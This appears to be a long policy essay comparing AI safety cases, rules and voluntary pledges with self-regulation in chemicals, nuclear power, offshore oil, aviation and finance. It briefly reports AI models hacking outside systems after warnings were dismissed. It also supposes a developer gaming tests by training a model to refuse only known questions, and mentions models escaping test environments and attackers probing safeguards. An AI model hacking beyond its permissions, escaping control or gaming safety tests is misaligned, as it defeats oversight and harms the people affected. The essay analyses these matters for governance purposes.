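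A safety case has four parts. The objective is the acceptable level of risk. The argument is the reasoning for why the model meets that objective, and the evidence supports each step. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the model and what safeguards are in place.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anybody can use through a free online account. They set the limit for unacceptable risk at a 1-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model can't do such harm even if it or its users try. It asks experts which abilities a catastrophe would require, then presents tests showing that the model lacks them. The tests include a safety margin because users may find ways to make the model more capable after release. Once improvements use up that margin,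 the developer has to write a new safety case.

The developer has to show that it followed its safety framework and explain why following it is enough. If the framework leaves out a serious danger, the reviewer can reject the developer's argument even if no rule mentions that danger. The developer can use whatever tests suit its model, so the requirement doesn't go out of date when testing methods change.

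The number in Buhl and colleagues' sketch makes the objective look more precise than the evidence can be. To be 95% confident of such a low risk from a clean record alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a disaster. The developer would instead have to rely on reasoning about what the model can do, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about that reasoning. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that a case like it would be good enough.

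As models improve, developers can no longer argue that their models are too weak to do serious harm. Several developers reached this point in 2025 over biological weapons. A developer in that position has to show that its safeguards work, or that the model wouldn't use its dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance for models with much more dangerous abilities.

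A regulator could block a release if the developer's case is weak. This would affect the speed of development as well as the amount of testing, and in Gan's model slowing down helped much more than spending on safety. A rule that lists required tests lets a developer move on as soon as it has completed them, whereas a developer that can't yet make a convincing case has to wait. Critics of strict approval, such as Beier and MacCarthy, would object to giving a regulator this power over every release. A legislature could limit that power to models above a set level of capability.

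Safety cases became common in industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that design rules didn't make companies think about the safety of the whole system. Other critics say that good safety cases are very hard to write and review, so a bad one can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

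### Objections to rules and to duties

Critics of rules usually complain that companies obey the wording and ignore the purpose. Schuett and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. An AI developer that knew which dangerous questions a test contained could train its model to refuse those questions but still answer similar ones. Testers could keep the questions secret and change them often, but developers would then be less certain of passing, which removes one advantage of having a rule.

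A high-level duty is harder to game than a detailed rule, but companies may not know what it requires. Schuett and colleagues expect companies' responses to depend on their attitude to risk. A cautious developer may delay a harmless model for months, while a bold one may do very little and hope that the regulator accepts it. This could leave the most careful company at a disadvantage. The regulator can reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance, as American food regulators did with their non-binding guides to writing a safety plan. Developers could follow the guidance or show that another method works equally well.

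Broad duties also give officials more discretion, which they can misuse. A regulator may reasonably be stricter with a developer that has hidden incidents before, but the same discretion lets it favour a company for political reasons. Close supervision also increases the risk of regulatory capture, because an official who works in a developer's offices, depends on its staff for explanations and may want a job there later could become too sympathetic to it. A detailed rule leaves less room for favouritism once it is in force. Under a broad duty, a government would need other protections, such as moving inspectors between companies and publishing the reasons for its decisions.

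Enforcement can be weak even if officials are honest. If a law requires "adequate" testing, a regulator has to prove that a developer's testing was inadequate in order to fine it, and the developer can hire respected experts to say that the testing was adequate. Safety cases help because the developer has to persuade the regulator before it releases the model. They help less if harm appears after the regulator has accepted the case, because the developer can then cite that acceptance in its defence.

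The most practical objection to high-level duties is that many regulators don't have the staff to enforce them. Schuett and colleagues respond that governments should urgently hire those staff, but a legislature may pass a duty and never provide the money. Enforcing a duty takes expert judgement for every model, while detailed rules need experts mainly when somebody writes or updates them. A government could borrow specialists for a few months to write a list of tests, and less specialised inspectors could then check that developers had carried out the tests.

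A legislature that doubts it will fund a strong regulator therefore has good reason to write more rules at the start, even if some will soon need changing. It could require tests for a few well-known dangers, set deadlines for reporting the results and guarantee access for outside testers. It could also include a broad duty to cover dangers not on the list, which the regulator could enforce more fully once it has hired people who can judge a developer's case.

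## What self-regulation and mandates achieved in other hazardous industries

Other industries have already tried most of these arrangements. Researchers have compared thousands of chemical plants, some covered by a safety code or planning law and others not. The evidence from nuclear power, offshore oil, aviation and finance consists mainly of histories of single regimes, several of which begin with a disaster. Researchers can learn from these histories how a safeguard failed, but can't use them to test how different rules would have worked.

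| Case | Who writes the procedure | Who checks it | Sanction | What people have measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (US chemicals) | A trade association writes broad codes and each company fills them in | The company itself, joined by outside certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion from the association | Toxic releases and accidents |
| State pollution-planning laws | Each plant | In Massachusetts, a planner authorised by the state | Legal action for having no plan, but in Massachusetts none for ignoring it | Toxic releases |
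| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The institute and its member companies | Teams that include staff from rival plants | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | Plant performance |
| US nuclear regulation | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with more left to each plant since the 1990s | Government inspectors | Fines and shutdown orders | Equipment failures and estimated accident risk |
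| British offshore safety cases | Each operator | A government regulator, before work starts | No permission to operate | Injuries and leaks, since disasters are rare |
| US aircraft certification | The regulator sets requirements and the manufacturer proposes how to meet them | Largely the manufacturer's own staff, acting for the regulator | Refusal of a certificate, or grounding | Crashes and deaths |
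| FINRA (US brokers) | FINRA, subject to a government regulator | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension and lifetime bans | Mostly individual scandals |

### A voluntary code for chemical companies

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Bhopal disaster had happened at one company's plant, but most people polled didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careless companies also damaged the reputations of careful ones. In 1989 the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

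The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from emergency planning to dealings with suppliers. The codes specified what companies had to organise but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association said it would expel persistent offenders, but in the programme's first decade it expelled nobody for falling short. Competition law also limited the penalties rival companies could impose on each other.

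*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, could work through peer pressure, shared values and the exchange of good ideas. The study used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. It compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, covering about 1,500 companies and 3,600 plants. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

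Some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each one by how small a spill a company must report to the authorities. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release in a given year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

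By this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its weighted releases by nearly half over the period, and the pace picked up after 1990, but members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that hadn't joined. Membership may also have protected companies that had an accident, since they could point to the code as proof that they took safety seriously.

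The gap between Responsible Care members and non-members was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that removed lasting differences between companies. That analysis depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so the evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse is weak. There is better evidence that it failed to make them improve faster, because no version of the analysis showed a benefit.

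The association considered embarrassment the best way to influence its members, and it held thousands of meetings a year at which companies could press each other to do better. But unlike the people who scolded cheats in Ostrom's experiments, Responsible Care's members knew mainly what other companies chose to report about themselves.

### Which companies joined

Companies chose whether to belong to the association, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. King and Lenox found that members tended to be large, to depend heavily on chemicals and to have names that business students recognised. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also tended to pollute more than similar companies, and to work in dirtier branches of the industry.

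Self-selection makes voluntary programmes hard to evaluate. A programme will look less effective than it is if companies join because they are struggling to cut pollution, and more effective than it is if they join because they were about to cut it anyway. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) gives an example from the timber industry. Louisiana-Pacific introduced a new environmental management system and reduced its waste after the government had sued it over air pollution, so the lawsuit may have caused both changes.

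Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with self-selection by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant under study. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do that work anyway, and membership covers all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. If the Louisiana plant then pollutes less than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the reason.

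In an early version of the study, membership didn't reduce pollution relative to plant size, and in several analyses it raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%. In the final 2013 results, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. The size of the effect clearly depends on the method, which also assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't help it in Louisiana. That is doubtful for a company with one engineering department, but such learning would make membership look better than it was, so it can't easily explain a harmful effect.

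### Adding outside certification

King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need "informed outsiders" who could investigate a company and had some power over it. The association moved in that direction in 2003, when it revised the programme to require every member, from 2005, to have a management system certified by outside experts.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on releases. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. The pollution result is more informative, because releases happen every year,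 while accidents are rare enough that a modest benefit could be hard to detect.

These results give reason to doubt that audits alone will make voluntary AI commitments effective. One likely reason for the results is that the certifiers examined management systems, and a company can keep good records and train its staff without reducing its pollution. Coglianese and Nash describe British evidence that fits this explanation. Facilities with formal environmental management systems kept better records and trained their workers more, but they had no fewer accidents than similar facilities. Other studies in their review did link such systems to lower pollution, although most of the companies had adopted them by choice.

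King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes tend to have both impartial checks and a threat from government or campaigners. Responsible Care added the checks, but its members could still leave the association and keep making chemicals.

### Laws that made factories write a plan

Massachusetts was negotiating a law while the chemical industry drafted its code. Residents of Woburn blamed toxic waste for a group of childhood leukaemia cases, and by the late 1980s campaigners seemed strong enough to get many chemicals banned. Companies negotiated to avoid bans, and in 1989 the legislature unanimously passed the Toxics Use Reduction Act.

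The Act is an unusually pure case of management-based regulation. A plant must study how it uses toxic chemicals, write a plan for using less of them and report to the state. A state-authorised planner certifies that the plan is thorough, but the plant doesn't have to carry it out or meet any target. On paper, these requirements look barely stronger than Responsible Care.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare how chemical releases changed in the 14 states that adopted laws in the 1990s requiring plants to trace their chemicals and plan reductions, and in the states that didn't. Plants that had to plan reduced their total releases by more, and were more likely to cut waste at its source instead of treating it afterwards. Managers who had to trace their chemicals probably found savings they had overlooked,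 which gave them a financial reason to carry out their plans.

A compulsory planning law therefore seems to have reduced chemical releases, as measured by the same public register, when a voluntary code with more than 100 practices had not. The comparison is inexact because Bennear counted total pounds, whereas King and Lenox adjusted for toxicity, and a plant can reduce its total by switching to a smaller amount of a more toxic chemical. Plants also don't have to report chemicals they use in small enough quantities, so some of the fall could come from plants that dropped below the reporting threshold. States choose their laws, much as companies choose their programmes, and a state with strong campaigners may put pressure on factories in other ways. But plants within a state couldn't opt out of its law, which removes the kind of self-selection that affected Responsible Care.

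The benefit may not last. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 study by the main scientific advisory body in the United States, cites Bennear's work as part of the evidence that the effects of planning rules are hard to sustain. Managers deal with the easy problems first, and after that the annual plan can become paperwork, which offshore oil workers call "pencil-whipping". When a federal law required risk plans from sites holding more than a set quantity of dangerous chemicals, some smaller firms avoided the rules by moving chemicals elsewhere, and stored some of them unsafely. AI laws that apply above a computing threshold give developers a similar reason to stay just below it.

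### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The best-known success of self-regulation comes from nuclear power, which the government already regulated closely. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The presidential commission on the accident warned that regulations alone could not make plants safe, and that concentrating on them could distract people from safety. By the end of the year the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

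INPO sets standards for running nuclear plants and sends a team to inspect each one roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch the operators at work and know from their own plants where people cut corners. INPO then grades the plant and shares the grade with the chief executives of all member companies, but not with the public. Keeping the grades confidential encourages frankness but leaves outsiders unable to judge the inspectors.

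A bad grade also costs the owner money, because the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. This works for damage to the plant, which the owner very much wants to insure. Insurance does much less to cover harm to the public. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, while a single airliner carries cover of $750 million to $2 billion.

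If a company still resists, INPO can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO had done this twice by 2000. The NRC then carried out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." He judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

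Reactors ran better afterwards. Around 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and by the early 2000s they produced about 90%, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. But reliability is only an indirect sign of safety, and INPO was one of several changes. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after the accident, and larger, more experienced companies later bought many of the plants. Every company with a reactor joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

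### From detailed nuclear rules to estimates of risk

The NRC's own approach changed more slowly. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that burned electrical cables and disabled much of the safety equipment. In 1980 the NRC responded with detailed fire rules. One option for protecting duplicate sets of cables was to keep them more than 20 feet apart, with nothing flammable between them, and to install detectors and sprinklers. Many older plants couldn't meet the rules without rebuilding, and the NRC granted a large number of exemptions.

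By then engineers had another method, probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each chain of failures is. Suppose a room has a fire once in 100 years, the sprinklers fail one time in 50, and the backup pump fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, all three happen together about once in 500,000 years. Engineers add up all the chains that end in a damaged reactor to get the plant's total risk and see which repairs would reduce it most. They might find that twenty feet of empty space matters a great deal in one room and hardly at all in another.

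In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy of using risk estimates more widely, and in 2004 it let nuclear plants replace the old fire rules with a programme based on their own risk analysis. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed" because officials still use judgement and keep many fixed requirements to protect against errors in the estimates. It reviews the analysis and always keeps inspectors at each plant. It limits how long each inspector stays at a plant so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

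American nuclear regulation therefore moved largely in the opposite direction from what Schuett and colleagues recommend for AI. The NRC began with detailed rules and relaxed some of them once it could judge the alternatives, using records of how often pumps, valves and sprinklers failed over thousands of reactor-years. Nobody has comparable figures for the safeguards on an AI model. People trying to get round a safeguard also look for its weakest point and tell others about it, so multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards could make a model look much safer than it is.

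### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

In July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, started a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited only weeks before and found little wrong. In 1990 the public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen recommended requiring each operator to make a safety case for its platform and moving oversight out of the energy department, which also promoted oil production.

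Britain adopted both recommendations. As the National Academies describe the regime, an operator must show that its safety plan follows from a rigorous analysis before it can begin work. The regulator's engineers examine the plan, suggest improvements and later spend long periods with the operator to see whether staff follow the plan. Norway has a similar regime. Both countries have avoided adding much detail to their planning rules because they worry that operators would stop thinking for themselves. They still have specific rules for common dangers with well-understood remedies.

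American regulators require plans too, but check them differently. Pipeline operators keep theirs on file until an inspector comes, and offshore operators hire outside auditors within two years of starting and then every three years. The National Academies link these methods to the agencies' difficulty in hiring specialists, which supports the objection that a broad duty depends on having staff who can enforce it. The pipeline regulator made its planning rules more detailed after doubts about some operators' safety. Small gas companies had also complained that they lacked the engineers to design a safety system, and asked for plain instructions instead.

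Measuring whether safety cases prevent disasters is much harder than measuring whether factories release fewer chemicals. A drop in worker injuries may be poor evidence that an explosion has become less likely, because explosions usually have different causes. Most offshore drilling contractors work in several countries, so a company that improves after an American rule may already have been following a British one. The National Academies concluded that claims for and against each type of regulation "are too often anecdotal". Britain's regime is a reasonable response to what went wrong on Piper Alpha, but the absence of a second disaster on that scale is weak evidence that safety cases work.

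### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

American aircraft must meet mandatory safety requirements, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and using them saves public money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The weakness is that the manufacturer pays the people who check its aircraft for the government.

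Boeing designed the 737 MAX with software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing let it move the tail about four times as far as first planned, but FAA engineers never received complete information about the change. In October 2018 in Indonesia and in March 2019 in Ethiopia, a false reading made the software push an aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

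In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of the responding employees who did this work for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure. The FAA also made mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft but let it fly while Boeing worked on a repair. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf and strengthened protection for those who report problems.

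The case is a warning about delegated checking, but it doesn't prove that government engineers would have done better overall, because manufacturers' employees also helped to certify the aircraft behind aviation's excellent safety record. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* puts the risk of dying on an airline flight below 1 in 98 million. It credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which airlines, manufacturers and government work together to study data on accidents and near misses and find dangers before they kill anyone. The article proposes a similar group for AI.

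Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, take a hopeful view of industry groups in aviation and nuclear power. They used incident statistics, expert assessments and case histories to draw four lessons from each industry. They argue that groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI developers set up, can use companies' expertise without burdening them too much. But each industry also had a regulator that could ground an aircraft or close a plant, so the two industries are better evidence for adding an industry group to a regulator than for replacing the regulator with one.

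### Binding self-regulation in finance

FINRA, which regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has the power over its members that Responsible Care lacked. A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so leaving means giving up the business. FINRA can fine a broker, order it to repay customers or ban it for life. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. Thomas, who wants a similar body for AI, puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

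FINRA can also change its rules quickly. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and prior approval, which often takes a few months. Most of its directors must come from outside the industry.

Self-regulation in the securities industry has had serious failures. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices for many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at their customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police its members and required more public representation on its board. The episode shows that companies in a self-regulating industry can cooperate against the public. FINRA also failed to stop Bernard Madoff, who ran one of the largest frauds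 in history while his firm was a member, though the SEC missed it too.

Thomas reports that the SEC has repeatedly compared this model with others and found that its expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk of capture. But the SEC supervises the system, so it is not a neutral judge. Every broker has to join, so researchers again lack a comparison group and can't say how much fraud would have occurred under direct government regulation.

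### Differences between AI and the older industries

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than any of these industries. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA has more than 3,000. A small group is easier to watch, and each member has more to lose if another causes a disaster. INPO had the same advantages, but its members mostly sold electricity in separate areas at regulated prices, so a company lost nothing by showing another how to run a plant more safely. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a developer that explains how it secured or tested a model may reveal how the model works. A dominant developer could also weaken a body that small more than one broker could weaken FINRA.

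The small number of companies also makes it hard to find out what works. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study the chemical industry partly because, in other concentrated industries, nearly all the firms tend to join a programme at once. If every frontier developer signs the same pledge or sells its models in California, there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Even if half of them stayed out, six companies in each group would be too few to separate the effect of a rule from ordinary differences between companies.

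AI also changes faster than reactors or oil platforms do. A nuclear inspector can return after two years and find the same reactor, but in that time an AI developer will have replaced its models several times. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) argues that testing before release has to keep up with abilities that are still changing, and that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about whether a drug works or an aircraft is fit to fly.

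Without an agreed measure of harm, a regulator may measure what is easy. The National Academies compare this to a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. For AI, the easy measure might be how often a model refuses to answer dangerous questions from a published list.

The chemical studies were possible only because the law made every factory report its releases in a common form, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care. The reports also prompted some managers to set targets, because they were shocked to find their companies among the country's worst polluters. King and Lenox observe that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Governments that want to know whether AI developers can regulate themselves therefore have a reason to require some reporting first. They could start with serious incidents, successful attacks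 on safeguards and the time each developer gave its testers, which are all easier to define than the risk of a catastrophe.

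## Pledges to governments, and how far companies kept them

No government required AI companies to report in a common format on the promises they made to the White House in 2023. Researchers checking whether the companies had kept those promises had to search through whatever each company chose to publish.

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and wrote that managing AI's risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments, and Congress has passed no law to replace them, so by their own terms they should still apply.

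The September version also closed the gap that CNAS pointed out. It applied to any new model more powerful than the signer's previous best, even if it only matched rivals' models.

### Scoring 16 companies on 30 questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signers in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The eight commitments are too vague to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers turned excerpts from the text into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence that it did what the excerpt describes, and no point if the evidence was thin or the researchers found none.

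They used only material that the companies had released by the end of 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and safety frameworks, and excluded leaks and press reports. For some questions they had to devise their own test. The companies had promised to "empower" trust and safety teams, for example, and a company got that point if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

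Two researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. They would have agreed on about half by tossing coins. The whole group then discussed the disputed cases. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, so even a company that wanted to comply fully might not have known how.

| Promise | Questions | Some of the results |
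|---|---|---|
| Have inside and outside testers attack models before release | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered every listed risk |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 3 | The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero |
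| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | The average was 34%, and 8 companies scored zero |
| Help people recognise AI-made images and sound | 4 | The average was 92%, although half the companies made no models of this kind |
| Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and tests | 7 | All 16 reported what their models could do |
| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 4 | Only Google and Inflection got the point for trust and safety teams |
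| Apply AI to major social problems and educate the public | 3 | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |

According to the published abstract, Wang and colleagues found an average score of 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

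The average was lowest for securing model weights, the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. No company met all three conditions, and only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17% and its body gives 22.9%, but the higher figure can't be right. If 11 companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three conditions, the average can't exceed 20.8%.

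Some of the high scores are misleading too. Eight companies made no models that produce images or sound, yet all eight got the full four points for helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound. Those points added 13 percentage points to each company's total.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group. They averaged about 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes advice on meeting voluntary commitments. But its members are also large model developers with plenty to publish, while some of the other signers mostly don't develop models. The first seven signers averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged less than 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business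 practices already fitted the promises better.

### Disclosure and conduct

A low score may mean that a company broke its promise or only that it did not report its work publicly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting clearly required companies to publish what they did. A company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, because the description could help a thief. The 17% score is therefore weak evidence that the weights were badly protected. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three conditions with published documents, so other companies could probably say more without much danger. An inspector bound to secrecy could check the details that are too risky to publish.

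A high score doesn't prove that a company is safe either. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

Most of the 30 questions concern whether a company tests, reports or joins something. Only the question about trust and safety teams comes close to asking whether staff can act on what they find, and OpenAI, the top scorer, failed it. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. These later events don't refute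 the scores, which describe the company at the end of 2024, but a company could have earned nearly all the points and still ignored such a warning.

The study also has no measurement from before the pledge. A developer that was already testing its models before July 2023 and kept doing so earned the same points as one that started because of the pledge. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but may have done so anyway because customers want that information. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, listing the steps they took on each promise, partly so that people can tell what changed.

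Asking companies directly can bring out facts they haven't published. A journalist at MIT Technology Review did this a year after the first pledge, and six of the seven original signers replied. Wang and colleagues recount that the replies contained more evidence of testing, marking of AI-made material and safety research than of information sharing and public reporting. The two methods gave broadly similar results, though both depend on what the companies were willing to say.

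### The Seoul promises and repeated scoring

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits in those frameworks. The 2023 commitments included no similar condition on developing or releasing models.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, as Bengio and colleagues did for 2025, but the promise to hold a model back is much harder to check. The company sets its own limits, judges whether a model has crossed them and can rewrite the framework, so it might never have to stop even if its models became much more dangerous. Outsiders would learn something if a developer cancelled a model because of its framework, but a developer that never does so may be careful, lucky or lenient in judging its own models.

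Repeated scoring can at least show whether companies are becoming more open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which Wang and colleagues based their method, scores developers each year on 100 questions about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. An older index from the organisation Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telephone companies on users' rights since 2015. A researcher who read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 campaign groups found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information.

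Such an index can embarrass a company into publishing more, and the register of toxic releases had a similar effect on some factory managers. But managers had to report to the register, whereas AI companies can raise their index scores by choosing what to disclose. A developer that ran weak tests and described them at length could also score higher than one that ran better tests and wrote less about them.

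### The pledges of 2026

Four more voluntary arrangements followed between June and December 2026. The White House arranged two, the French president arranged one, and King Charles III arranged one.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Main promises | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review framework, under an executive order of June | Any developer that chooses to | Let the government see powerful models before release | Federal agencies | None, and the government can't block a release |
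| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Set up internal controls, audits and board oversight, and meet regularly to agree on standards | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | None announced |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch government's list, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Disclose risks, be able to shut models down, support outside testing "where appropriate" and share warnings | National authorities and outside evaluators, with no new body | None |
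| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | No list of signers, but people from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI contributed | Ten principles, including human accountability and prudence at the frontier | Nobody | None |

The federal review under the June order mainly concerns models that are good at hacking, which national security agencies could see early, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The review could help even though officials can't block or delay a release. If they found that a model could hack into power stations, they could warn the owners, and a developer that ignored their findings would find it hard to defend that choice if an attack followed. But officials can review only the models that companies agree to show them.

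The Joint Commitment, which the White House also calls its Accord on Super Intelligence, says more about how companies should organise themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and to keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Alignment means how far a model does what its developers intend.
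2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The audits in the third layer could be more useful than the certificates that Responsible Care required of chemical companies, which showed mainly that a company had a management system. An auditor who has to say whether a control works might try to bypass it. But the accord leaves much of the design to the companies, so it is open to Wheeler's objection that developers define the scope of their own oversight. For example, an auditor allowed to examine only biological safeguards won't find that a model can escape from its test environment.

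The fourth layer addresses managers who ignore warnings by having the safety team report to directors as well as executives. But the board is the accord's final authority. If its committee decides that a risk is worth taking, no outsider has the right to see the audit or overrule the decision. The nuclear industry's inspectors also keep their grades from the public, but they can report an uncooperative company to a regulator that can close the plant.

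### The wording of the Paris Call

The Paris Call is longer than the accord and covers governments as well as companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the signers promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. This promise adds most where a government has endorsed a voluntary standard. Companies already have to comply with standards that are law, and where the authorities have neither written nor recognised a standard, there is nothing to comply with.

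The Paris promise on outside testing is weaker than the one from 2023. In 2023, companies agreed to a testing programme that drew on independent experts for every major release within its scope. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation where it is proportionate to the risk and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already gives outside testers only three days with a model could reasonably read this wording as allowing it to continue doing so.

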